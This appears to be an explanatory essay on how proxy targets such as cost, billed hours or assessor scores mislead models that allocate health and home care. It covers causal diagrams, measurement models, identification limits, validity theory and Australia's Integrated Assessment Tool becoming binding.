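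Suppose half of a home care agency's clients live in a generous region and half in a tight one. Clients in both regions need an average of 10 hours of help a week, but those in the generous region receive 2 hours more than they need and those in the tight region 2 hours less, so average hours are 12 and 8. Each client's hours also vary from year to year for temporary reasons, such as a holiday or a hospital stay. This variation is as large as the lasting differences in need within a region (both have a standard deviation of 4 hours). So when someone's hours differ from the regional average, about half of the difference is likely to last.

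Anna, in the generous region, and Beth, in the tight one, each received 10 hours a week last year.

1. Anna was 2 hours below her region's average. Half of that gap should last, so her expected hours next year are 12 − 1 = 11.
2. Beth was 2 hours above her region's average, so her expected hours are 8 + 1 = 9.
3. The lasting part of each gap reflects need, which averages 10 in both regions. Anna's expected need is therefore 10 − 1 = 9 hours, and Beth's is 10 + 1 = 11.

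A model given last year's hours and the region will predict 11 hours for Anna and 9 for Beth. These are the best possible predictions of the hours they will receive, but they put the two women in the wrong order of need, and each is 2 hours away from what the woman needs. A model given only last year's hours will predict 10 for both, which is 1 hour away from what each needs. Over all the agency's clients, adding the region reduces the typical error (root mean square) in predicting hours from 4.99 to 4.90 but raises the error in predicting need from 3.06 to 3.46. The agency would see only the improvement, because it has no record of need.

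Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition for this. Let Y be true need, Y′ the recorded target, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. If the model is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

Leaving the feature out helps if, among people who are alike on X, the feature goes up with the target and down with need, or the reverse. In the example, among clients with the same past hours, those in the generous region receive more hours next year than those in the tight region but need fewer. Leaving the feature out also helps if it has no average relationship with need among people who are alike on X.

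Analysts can calculate the covariance with the target from their data, but they have to make assumptions about the covariance with need, and the answer depends on those assumptions. In the example, adding the region does harm even if clients in the generous region need somewhat more help, but this is certain only if the difference in average need is less than the 4-hour gap in generosity. If the difference were much larger, the region would be a useful guide to need and the model should include it.

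The result depends on systematic error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the target differs from need only by independent random error, extra features generally improve predictions of need, as analysts usually assume. Billed hours in Ontario probably reflect regional budgets as well as need, so adding region to the Personal Support Algorithm could make its groups a worse guide to need.

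Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the data that Obermeyer's team released, in which synthetic values replace the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past costs, age, sex and race, for a total of 150 predictors. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients. The researchers removed past costs and demographics together, so we can't tell from this comparison which did more harm. Still, the result shows that an agency with only a cost target can sometimes find more people in need by using less data.

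### What would happen under a different decision

A target can also mislead when it measures the right thing and every record is correct. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a neural network that the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on in the 1990s to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthma patients lower priority for the care that was keeping many of them alive.

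The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. The death records were accurate, but they showed who died under the care patients actually received. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It arises when the recorded target differs from the target as decision makers define it, usually because they want to know about a situation that did not occur.

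The same thing can happen in home care. Suppose 100 people with dementia would each have a 40% chance of entering a care home this year without help at home, and a 10% chance with it. An agency helps 90 of them. On average, 9 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10 enter a care home, or 13 in all. Among 100 people with arthritis, none of whom get help, 20 enter a care home. A model trained on these records will rate people with dementia as being at lower risk, at 13% against 20%. These are the right figures for planning care home places, provided the agency keeps helping the same people. If the agency moved its help to people with arthritis because of the model's ranking, the risk for people with dementia would rise to 40%.

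Tal distinguishes this bias from errors in recording or diagnosis, which better data collection can reduce. More records from the same agency would repeat the pattern, because the agency would still be helping the same people. Tal compares the problem with measuring time. The official second refers to a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and report the uncertainty. In health care, analysts and decision makers would have to state what they want to hold equal, then use causal methods and clinical knowledge to estimate what would have happened. This is hard in the dementia example, because the 10 people without help may have refused it for reasons that also affect their risk, such as living with a daughter.

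Predicting illness instead of cost doesn't remove this problem either. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most from care management, but assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. A very sick patient whose conditions extra nursing couldn't improve would rank high on any measure of illness but gain little from the programme.

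### Why developers keep the wrong target

*Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers chose the targets for machine-learning tools that use the free text in health records to support clinical decisions. The study appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The researchers searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 and found 72 records. After they removed duplicates and screened the rest, 10 articles met their criteria. For each article, they worked out what the model would have to predict to meet its stated clinical goal and compared this with what it did predict.

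Three of the 10 had a target that did not fit the goal:

- A tool for sorting referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists was meant to apply the hospital's priority criteria. Its developers trained it on past decisions that did not always follow those criteria, because relabelling the records would have taken too long.
- A tool for detecting depression in cancer patients was meant to find cases that doctors miss. In the training data, patients whose depression doctors had missed counted as not depressed.
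- A tool for low back pain was meant to suggest the best treatment. Its target was the treatment to which patients had been referred, and the developers had no data on whether that treatment worked.

In all three cases the available dataset determined the target, and the developers discussed this problem in their articles. They carried on because the data still served other goals, such as saving staff time or testing whether text improves predictions. They were less frank in their summaries. The abstract of the back pain article, for instance, mentions suggesting "optimal treatments", which the model could not do.

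Kernahan and colleagues say that their sample is too small to show how common such problems are. Three in 10 could also be an undercount, because they relied only on the articles and could have missed flaws that the developers did not mention. But the cases show that recognising a bad target is often easier than replacing it. In each case, a suitable dataset would have needed months of relabelling, screening or follow-up that the project lacked the resources for. Kernahan and colleagues recommend that developers use the clinical goal to specify what data they need, and decide in advance when to abandon a project.

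### Targets for social need

The source of a target can matter a lot for social needs such as food, housing and transport. Health systems can ask patients about these needs with a questionnaire, or infer them with a computable definition, which is a set of rules or a model that classifies patients from their health records. Questionnaires take time, and clinics use them unevenly. In *Development and validation of computable social phenotypes for health-related social needs*, Gregory, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that staff sometimes decide whom to screen by a patient's appearance, and that answer rates differ between spoken and written questions. A computable definition would avoid these problems if it agreed with what patients report.

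To find out, the researchers surveyed 1,550 adult primary care patients in Indiana and Florida with four previously tested questionnaires and linked the answers to the patients' health records. They tried two kinds of definition. In the first, experts wrote rules that counted a need as present if any of several signs appeared, such as a diagnosis code for homelessness or a referral to a food pantry. In the second, the researchers trained models on 78 features from the records, with the survey answers as the target. The table gives each definition's sensitivity, which is the share it identified of the patients who reported a need.

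| Need | Patients reporting it | Sensitivity of rules | Sensitivity of trained model | AUC of rules | AUC of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 40.8% | 11.9% | 54.0% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Housing | 41.0% | 6.8% | 44.4% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Money | 36.1% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Transport | 30.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Any of these | 63.1% | 60.1% | 80.2% | 0.68 | 0.75 |

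The rules for food, housing and transport performed close to chance overall, though a positive result could be informative. When the rules identified a transport problem, the patient had reported one 92% of the time. But an analyst who used the housing rules as a target would train a model on labels that miss 93% of the patients who say their housing is unstable. In Bradshaw's terms, the survey measures felt need, while a diagnosis code or referral appears only when a patient has mentioned the need and a clinician has recorded it or acted on it. Patients who decline a referral may have no record of the need.

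The trained models did better, but Gregory and colleagues still rate them as poor to fair. All five were also less accurate for patients who were Hispanic or not White. The researchers suspect this is because the models relied on features such as missed appointments and number of visits, which depend on access to care as well as social need. The rules left these features out and performed about equally for all groups, but this means little because they were barely better than chance. Even with a good target, then, a model can be less accurate for some groups because its features can still reflect differences in access to care.

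When the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that an agency collect it for a smaller group and use that group to check which features help. A survey of 1,550 people may be too small to train a strong model, but it is large enough to show that a housing code misses nearly everyone with a housing problem.

### When the better target is an assessment score

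In care and disability services, the obvious replacement for cost is a score from a standard assessment. The score is closer to need than cost is, and it doesn't fall when a region cuts its budget, unless the cuts also affect how assessors rate people. But scores are imperfect targets too. Assessors can disagree, as they did over Scotland's Indicator of Relative Need. People who never asked for an assessment also have no score, and a model trained on those who did may misjudge them.

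Extra features can cause the same problem here. Suppose that assessors in one office rate people 5 points lower than assessors elsewhere for the same level of need. If an analyst adds the office to the model, it will predict the recorded scores more accurately but people's needs less accurately, as happened with the region for Anna and Beth. If people near that office do need less help, the analyst should keep the office in the model. The scores would look the same in both cases, so the agency would need other evidence, such as ratings of the same people by assessors from that office and from elsewhere.

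## The case for modelling the measurement itself

The number of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it also contains errors that a model will reproduce. Measurement specialists think no single recorded value should stand for need. Social scientists often study things they can't observe by collecting several imperfect indicators and stating how each depends on the unobserved quantity. An analyst can estimate need this way, then train a model to predict the estimate.

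Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, apply this approach to fairness. They argue that removing a racial disparity from one proxy for health does not remove it from the other proxies, which reflect different aspects of health. They therefore ask developers to collect several independent measures of the outcome, any of which may contain errors.

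### The method step by step

Suppose a home care agency wants to estimate need this way. The analyst first chooses several indicators that depend on a person's need, such as the assessor's total score, the number of falls in the past year and a relative's account of how much help the person requires. Ideally these come from different sources, so that one assessor's mistake does not affect all of them.

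Next, the analyst writes a measurement model. The simplest kind has one latent variable, or factor:

yₖ = τₖ + λₖθ + εₖ

Here yₖ is a person's value on indicator k, and θ is the person's need, which is the same in every indicator's equation. The loading λₖ is how much the indicator rises when need rises by one unit, and the intercept τₖ is its expected value when θ is 0. The error εₖ is everything else that affects the indicator. Need has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose a scale, for instance by setting the mean of need to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one group.

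The analyst then allows the parameters to differ by group. If g is 1 for men and 0 for women, the equation becomes

yₖ = τₖ + δₖg + λₖθ + εₖ,

where δₖ is the expected difference on that indicator between men and women with the same need. If δₖ is not 0, the indicator shows differential item functioning (DIF). Loadings can differ by group too.

To estimate the parameters, the analyst looks at how the indicators vary together. Indicators that rise and fall with the others get high loadings, and an indicator that mostly varies on its own gets a low one. A second equation predicts need from the agency's other records, x₁, x₂ and so on:

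θ = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ,

where the γs are weights and ζ is the part of need that the records do not predict. The analyst can fit both equations at once, then use the second for people whom nobody has assessed.

This lets the agency deal with an office whose assessors rate everyone 5 points too low. If that office's clients score low but fall as often as clients elsewhere, and their relatives report as much need for help, the model will attribute the low scores to the office (as a δ) rather than to low need.

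### Eight indicators of health

Boeschoten and colleagues tried the method on the synthetic hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. Their latent variable is health, and its eight indicators are the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, diabetes severity, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost. Race and the previous year's records predict health. They fitted the model to half of the data and calculated risk scores for the other half, entering every patient's race as Black so that two patients with the same records got the same score.

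The researchers compared this score with two others that predict cost. The table shows how many more or fewer chronic conditions White patients had than Black patients with the same risk score.

| Risk score | White patients' difference in chronic conditions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cost | −0.96 | −1.06 to −0.86 |
| Predicts cost, race held constant | −0.58 | −0.68 to −0.48 |
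| Predicts latent health, race held constant | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |

The disparity almost disappeared, but the test favours the latent score because the number of chronic conditions was one of its eight indicators, while the other two scores predicted only cost. An outcome left out of the model would have been a harder test. The comparison also lacks a model that predicts chronic conditions alone, so it doesn't show that eight indicators work better than a single good one.

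Holding race constant is also open to dispute. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024) uses group membership to estimate how ill people are. In its model, latent severity changes steadily after a patient's first visit. Groups can differ in how ill they are at that visit, how fast they get worse, and how often they see a doctor at a given severity. The researchers prove that ignoring any of these differences makes a model underestimate severity in the disadvantaged group. In records of heart failure patients from a New York hospital system, Black and Asian patients started care at a more severe stage than White patients, and Black patients had 10% fewer visits than White patients at the same severity. Accounting for these differences raised the share of Black and Hispanic patients the model classed as high-risk.

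If these differences are real, two patients with identical records can have different expected severity, and a score that holds race constant leaves out that information. Boeschoten and colleagues accept this so that patients with identical records get the same score. Even with better measurement, a health system has to choose between using that information and treating identical records identically.

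### Drawing the causes of a record

Much of the disagreement about proxies is about what causes what, and researchers increasingly use causal diagrams to make their assumptions explicit. Each quantity in a diagram is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, propose a general diagram for decisions that people make with a model's help. Its nodes are the outcome that decision makers care about, the recorded proxy, the decision, the characteristics in the records, and causes that the records omit, such as something a social worker learned in a phone call. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, add the person's group. In home care, the most important arrows are these:

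| Arrow | Example | What it means for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Need → record | The agency bills more hours for a woman who needs more help | The record carries information about need |
| Group → record | The agency bills fewer hours for the same need in a region with a tight budget | The target has label bias |
| Decision → later need | A home helper prevents a fall | The records show need only under past decisions |
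| Decision → record | A visiting nurse notes problems that nobody else would have seen | Errors differ between people with and without help |
| Unobserved cause → decision and later need | A woman who lives with her daughter declines help and also copes better | People with and without help are not comparable |

Researchers often leave out most of these arrows. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with algorithmic help. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the proxy was the outcome of interest, that the model had all the information the person had, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

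Mhasawade and colleagues call a proxy that need affects unbiased if it does not depend on group among people with the same need. Cost is biased by this definition. They added race to a model that predicts cost, using the same synthetic hospital data. Black and White patients at the 55th percentile of risk then had equal costs, but the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score widened.

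This seems to conflict with Boeschoten and colleagues' result, where including race in a cost model narrowed the gap. The results differ because the two teams calculated the scores differently. Mhasawade and colleagues entered each patient's actual race, so the model could lower Black patients' scores to match the smaller amounts spent on them. Boeschoten and colleagues prevented this by entering the same race for everyone.

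Mhasawade and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew the true outcome. They could detect the unfairness of a model trained on a biased proxy by testing it against an unbiased one, but they detected less of it when the unbiased proxy was noisy. An agency that checks its model against a noisy measure may therefore find no disparity even when one exists.

### How allocations shape later training data

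An agency's allocations this year change the data it trains on next year, because they affect both clients' needs and how those needs are recorded. In the earlier example, clients in two regions need an average of 10 hours a week but receive 12 in one region and 8 in the other. If the agency sets next year's hours with a model trained on these records, it will again provide about 12 and 8, and the new records will seem to confirm the predictions. But if too little help leads to falls, clients in the region that provides 8 hours might soon need 11 while their records still show 8.

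Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe the same loop in lending. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default. A model trained on the defaults then gives the bank a reason to refuse the group loans.

Health care offers some evidence of such an effect. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-analysed the synthetic hospital data. They divided patients into high and low groups by cost and by chronic conditions, and treated the conditions as the true measure of need. Among patients with few conditions, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the care management programme and 64% of those in it. Among patients with many conditions, cost wrongly indicated low need for 39% of those outside the programme and 13% of those in it.

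The researchers think this is consistent with closer supervision, which adds to a patient's costs. But they acknowledge that enrolment was not random. The hospital chose patients largely because it expected them to be expensive, so they might have cost more even if the programme had done nothing. Only 452 of the 48,784 records were for enrolled patients. On these figures, one error rate for everyone would be badly wrong for the people who received the service, whatever the reason.

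### Correcting for error and treatment together

Guerdan and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes and requires two error rates for each decision. The false positive rate α is the share of people without the outcome whose records show it, and the false negative rate β is the share of people with the outcome whose records miss it. If p is a person's true risk, the risk that appears in the records is

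recorded risk = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β).

Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 0.3 among people without home care. A recorded risk of 40% then means a true risk of 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Suppose also that people with home care see a nurse every week, so their records miss fewer problems (β is 0.1) but include more false alarms (α is 0.2). For them, a recorded risk of 40% means a true risk of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

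The method builds this correction into training by changing the penalty for each kind of mistake, so that training on flawed records gives the same result, on average, as training on true outcomes. It also gives extra weight to people who received a decision that was unusual for someone with their characteristics. For example, if an agency helps most people with dementia, the few it did not help count for more when the model learns what happens without help. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of person had some chance of either decision.

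The error rates are harder to obtain, because nobody observes the true outcome. Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from outside knowledge, which they call anchor assumptions. If an analyst knows that some people have no risk, any recorded risk for them must come from false positives, which gives α. If some people are certain to have the outcome, the gap between their recorded risk and 100% gives β. The true average risk, perhaps from a separate study, can replace either of these facts.

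The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew every true outcome. The table shows how accurately several models predicted what would happen without treatment, across five combinations of error rates with 60,000 cases each.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, no correction | 47–56% |
| True outcomes, treatment ignored | 60–62% |
| Recorded outcomes, corrected for treatment only | 51–75% |
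| Both corrections, estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Both corrections, known error rates | 73–75% |
| True outcomes without treatment for everyone (impossible in practice) | 77% |

With known error rates, the method came close to the best possible result. With estimated rates, it did better than correcting for treatment alone in only three of the five combinations, even though the anchor assumptions were true by design. When both error rates were 20%, correcting for treatment alone reached 75%, compared with 67% for the full method with estimated rates. Equal error rates do not change which side of 50% a person's risk falls on, so correcting them could improve the result only a little, while bad estimates could make it worse.

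The researchers then deliberately introduced errors into the outcome data from two trials, one on Oregon's lottery for public health insurance and one on job training. With known error rates, the method estimated treatment effects about as well as a model trained on the original outcomes. When the rates had to be estimated, the results depended heavily on the anchors. The estimates were poor when the method assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, because the highest risk of a new chronic condition in the Oregon data was only about 85%. Under that assumption, even perfect records would seem to miss about 15% of cases.

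### Separating the sources of assessors' errors

When the target is an assessor's rating, an analyst can also model how the rating came about. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat all human labelling of training data as measurement. Applied to care, their basic model is

rating = true value + difficulty of the case + assessor's habits + error on the day.

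A man whose abilities change from hour to hour is hard for anyone to rate. A strict assessor gives everyone low scores, and a tired one makes mistakes. In an extended version of the model, the true value can also differ between assessors, because each interprets the question in their own consistent way. For example, two assessors may disagree about whether a man who never learned to cook needs help with meals, and each may give the same answer next month. Averaging more ratings would hide this disagreement without resolving it, because the assessors define need differently.

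Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. Two months later, they reviewed their own and each other's answers and explanations. When the researchers measured errors against the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. Some of this difference results from the method, because the researchers used the answers themselves to identify ambiguous pairs. When they counted an answer as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, nearly all of the variation they could attribute came from differences between people, and almost none from differences between sentence pairs.

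The study's conclusion that the task fits individual truths better than one shared truth seems too strong. When people reviewed each other's answers, the choice of sentence pair mattered almost as much as the choice of reviewer, and four people are too few to estimate how much people differ in general. A care agency can learn more from the study's design, in which several people judged the same cases more than once. With only one assessor and one visit per client, the agency would have a single number and no way to separate the parts of the equation.

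### The identification problem

The main objection to measurement models is that the data often cannot determine the answer. Statisticians call a quantity identified if only one value of it fits the observable data. With a single indicator, need is not identified. In the running example, the scores have a variance of 125, of which 100 comes from need and 25 from random error. An analyst who has only the scores can calculate the total, but cannot tell this split from one in which 75 comes from need and 50 from error.

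A second indicator helps, but only with an assumption about the errors. Suppose two assessors rate everyone independently, each assessor's scores have a variance of 125, and the covariance between them is 100. If the assessors' errors are unrelated among people with the same need, the variance of need must be 100, or 80% of the variance in scores. But if some people understate their difficulties to every assessor, and this adds a variance of 20, the variance of need could be only 80, or 64% of the total. The scores would look the same in both cases, and more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

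Boeschoten and colleagues' model relies on this assumption of independent errors, but some of its indicators probably violate it. Avoidable costs are part of total costs, so an unusually expensive hospital stay raises both. Diabetes is likely to raise both a patient's blood sugar and their count of chronic conditions. The model could treat the resulting correlations as reflecting health.

Comparing groups requires a further assumption about which items work the same way in each group. Suppose men and women have the same average ratings for washing and dressing, but men's average rating for meals is 1 point higher. If the washing and dressing items work the same way for both, men and women have equal need and the meals item overstates men's need by 1 point. If the meals item works the same way for both, men need more help and the other two items each understate their need by 1 point. Both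 accounts fit the ratings perfectly. Most people would choose the first, because it involves one faulty item instead of two and because fewer men in older generations learned to cook. That is a good argument, but it relies on knowledge about men and cooking, not on the model. And if men scored 1 point higher on all three items, we could not tell from the ratings whether men needed more help or all three items overstated their need.

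The same difficulty affects Boeschoten and colleagues' estimates of DIF. They estimate that at the same level of health, White patients' care cost 21.9% more than Black patients' care. This estimate assumes that only the cost indicator differs by race and that the other seven work the same way for both groups. But when they repeated the procedure for each of the other indicators, they found that all eight differed by race. Each estimate therefore rests on an assumption that the other estimates contradict. Some of the differences are small enough that this may matter little, but the confidence interval of 18.7% to 25.2% understates the uncertainty in the 21.9% figure.

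Other methods need similar assumptions. Chiang and colleagues let groups differ in severity, progression and visits, but not in how severity shows up in symptoms and test results. They note that their model would not be identified if they allowed that too. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased proxy to detect a biased one, and they do not know how to do so without it. This is a serious limitation for a care agency, because assessors may describe the same disability differently in men and women, and the agency may have no record free of this bias.

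Even a perfectly identified factor may not represent need. The latent variable in Boeschoten and colleagues' model is whatever cholesterol, kidney function, costs and the other indicators have in common. None of these indicators measures whether a person can wash or dress, so a care agency could not use the factor to set hours of help, however well the model fits.

### Varying the assumptions

Proponents of measurement models usually reply that every target rests on assumptions, and that a measurement model at least makes them explicit. An analyst who trains a model on cost and calls the result need has assumed that the two are the same, which is a much stronger assumption than independent errors. If nobody can test an assumption, the analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumption over a plausible range and reporting how the answer changes.

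Suppose an agency suspects that assessments understate men's need by between 0 and 5 points, and that people qualify for high support if their need is 60 or more. Leaving random error aside, a man who scores 50 has a true need between 50 and 55, so he does not qualify. A man who scores 57 has a true need between 57 and 62, so whether he qualifies depends on how large the understatement is. If men's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 15% of men score between 55 and 60 and are in the same position.

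Fawkes and colleagues offer a general version for checking whether a model is fair. The analyst draws a causal diagram of the suspected bias, sets a limit on its size, and adds anything else known about the situation. An algorithm then calculates the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. They applied it to 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods, in fields such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions. By their count, 69% had a biased proxy as the target, and all had at least one of the three problems they examined.

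For many fairness measures, realistic amounts of bias gave ranges too wide to be useful. The most robust measure was the difference in how often each group gets a favourable prediction. Errors in the recorded outcome cannot affect this measure because its calculation does not use that outcome. But for the same reason, it cannot show whether the people who get help are the ones who need it. Measures of how often a favourable prediction is right were the most sensitive to bias, though they are closer to what a care agency wants to know.

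A very wide range is disappointing, but it is less misleading than a precise figure that depends on an unstated assumption. It can also show where better data would help most. In the example, the agency would learn little from a second visit to men who score 40 or 70. It could instead choose some of the men who score between 55 and 60, observe them at home for a few days, and use the findings to narrow the range of 0 to 5 points.

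## The case against letting a predicted need decide

An agency can learn from a sensitivity analysis that a man who scores 57 has a true need between 57 and 62, but not what to do for him. Critics of automated allocation think that better measurement would not settle this either, because deciding how much help someone should get involves judgements that no score contains. They accept using a score, or a model's prediction of one, to inform the decision, but object to using it as a replacement.

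### What a score leaves open

Bradshaw treated "X is in need" as partly a value judgement. An assessor can establish X's state, and a model can predict it, but whether X should have 14 hours of help a week also depends on X's circumstances and on what the help is for.

Suppose two 75-year-old men both have an estimated need of 58. Neither can shower, dress or drive without help. The first lives with his wife, who helps him every morning and wants to continue. The second lives alone and tells the assessor that he would rather skip two showers a week than give up singing in his Thursday choir. An agency could reasonably give the second man more hours and let him use some of them for transport.

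Part of the difference between the men is missing information. The agency could record who lives in the house, and a model could use the answer. The choir is harder to deal with because, even if the agency recorded it, someone would still have to decide whether to spend public money on getting him there. Past decisions would show what assessors had done for similar people, but not whether those decisions were right.

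One reply is that legislators can settle such questions in advance. If a parliament decides that home care pays for washing before it pays for choirs, a rule that applies this priority contains a value judgement made by an elected body instead of an individual assessor. This is a good answer to the objection that rules can't reflect values, but it works less well for people whose situation the rule-makers did not foresee. The disagreement is then mostly about whether anyone should have the power to depart from the rule, and when.

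### Validity as a property of a use

The American psychologist Samuel Messick gave this position its standard theoretical support in "Validity", a chapter in the 1989 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretations people make of a score and the actions they take because of it. Researchers often call an instrument "validated", which wrongly implies that validity is a permanent feature of the questionnaire. On Messick's account, a score can be valid for one purpose, such as forecasting a region's demand, and not for another, such as setting one patient's hours of care.

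Messick set out what an evaluation should cover in a grid with two rows and two columns. Applied to home care, it looks like this:

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether the score reflects need for care | Whether it also helps to set the right hours for these clients |
| Consequences | What values lie behind a label such as "low need" | What happens to clients when the agency uses it this way |

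The bottom row is controversial. James Popham, in "Consequential Validity: Right Concern – Wrong Concept" (1997), agreed that test users should study consequences but thought that calling them part of validity confuses the accuracy of an inference with the merits of a policy. Denny Borsboom and colleagues went further in "The Concept of Validity" (2004), arguing that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores, so validity doesn't depend on how the test is used.

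Messick thought that a bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, which is a narrower view than critics sometimes suggest. The flaw could be that the score leaves out part of the construct or that it picks up something else. If a woman with dementia gets too few hours of care because the scale doesn't measure memory, the scale is at fault. But Messick and Popham could agree that the policy is at fault if the scale places her correctly and the government pays too little for people at her level.

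They could also agree that a new use needs new evidence. When an agency makes an advisory score binding, it starts relying on the score being right for each person, even if the questionnaire and the calculation stay the same. Before, it relied on an assessor to notice when the score was wrong. Australia recently made this change.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australian assessors complete a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) when an older person applies for government-funded aged care. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has used the answers to set people's funding under Support at Home, the national home care programme. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, and the aged care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that the health department insists it is not artificial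 intelligence. Although it is not a trained model, it raises the same measurement problem as one, because it turns answers about a person into a number that stands for their need.

The most detailed account of how it works is in emails and briefing notes released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The questionnaire includes 11 validated instruments, and assessors use one or more of them as the case requires. Among them are a mobility index, a depression scale, two incontinence scales and two tests of cognition, one of which is for Indigenous Australians. The algorithm then considers three things:

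1. what the person can do;
2. how well their needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar function and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations that give each factor a weight. In an internal email of October 2025, an official noted that the separate algorithm that classifies care home residents has the same arrangement.

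The result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a more basic support programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support. When the programme began, the levels ranged from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Support at Home classifications 1–8* by the care provider Trilogy Care. Level 3 was worth A$21,966 and Level 4 A$29,696, so a person placed in Level 3 who should be in Level 4 would lose A$7,730 a year.

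Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts set the standard of need by estimating how much support someone would require, given their answers to the assessment. In Bradshaw's terms, this is normative need. Using expert estimates avoids one weakness of Ontario's Personal Support Algorithm, whose developers inferred need from the hours that agencies had supplied. But the result then depends on the experts' judgement, and experts can disagree.

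The article also warns that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm combines the scores. If it adds them up, independent errors partly cancel out. If its result depends on every score being right, errors compound quickly. With 11 instruments that are each right 95% of the time, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹). Assessors rarely need all 11, so that figure is a worst case. It is harder to answer the article's other criticism, that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Validating each instrument separately can't fill that gap, because it tests the instrument's own scores and not the funding level that the algorithm derives from them.

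### A trial of the questions

The department began a three-month trial of the IAT in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry's review, one of the released documents, found large gaps. Fewer than 3% of people had completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for those scales. Assessors seldom used the two cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. They used the mobility index almost only in comprehensive assessments, which are for people with more complex needs.

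Taylor Fry's opinion mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, not one that would determine funding directly. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling, and its scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It said it would be prudent to run a classification system for a period without direct effects on funding before full implementation. At the time, the department had not decided how much responsibility a human would keep.

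The department says it used more data, from over 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, to inform later changes to the algorithm. These records show how people's answers are distributed and how many people each version of the rules would place at each level, but not whether a person at Level 3 should have been at Level 4, unless someone judged that independently.

The department's 2023 live trial tested the questions and gathered answers to them, but it did not test what would happen to people if the algorithm's results were final. This explains why the department can point to a trial while Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reports that officials' evidence at a Senate hearing showed the algorithm was never trialled before its rollout.

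### How the results became binding

The department's May 2025 guide let assessors accept or adjust the algorithm's results and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals, according to HelloCare. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove their power to adjust results dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

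The change took effect with the new programme on 1 November 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing called it a clarification in talking points prepared for the day before. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home. They could not override it to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from Level 3 to Level 4, the department's example. The reason was that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different one. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers.

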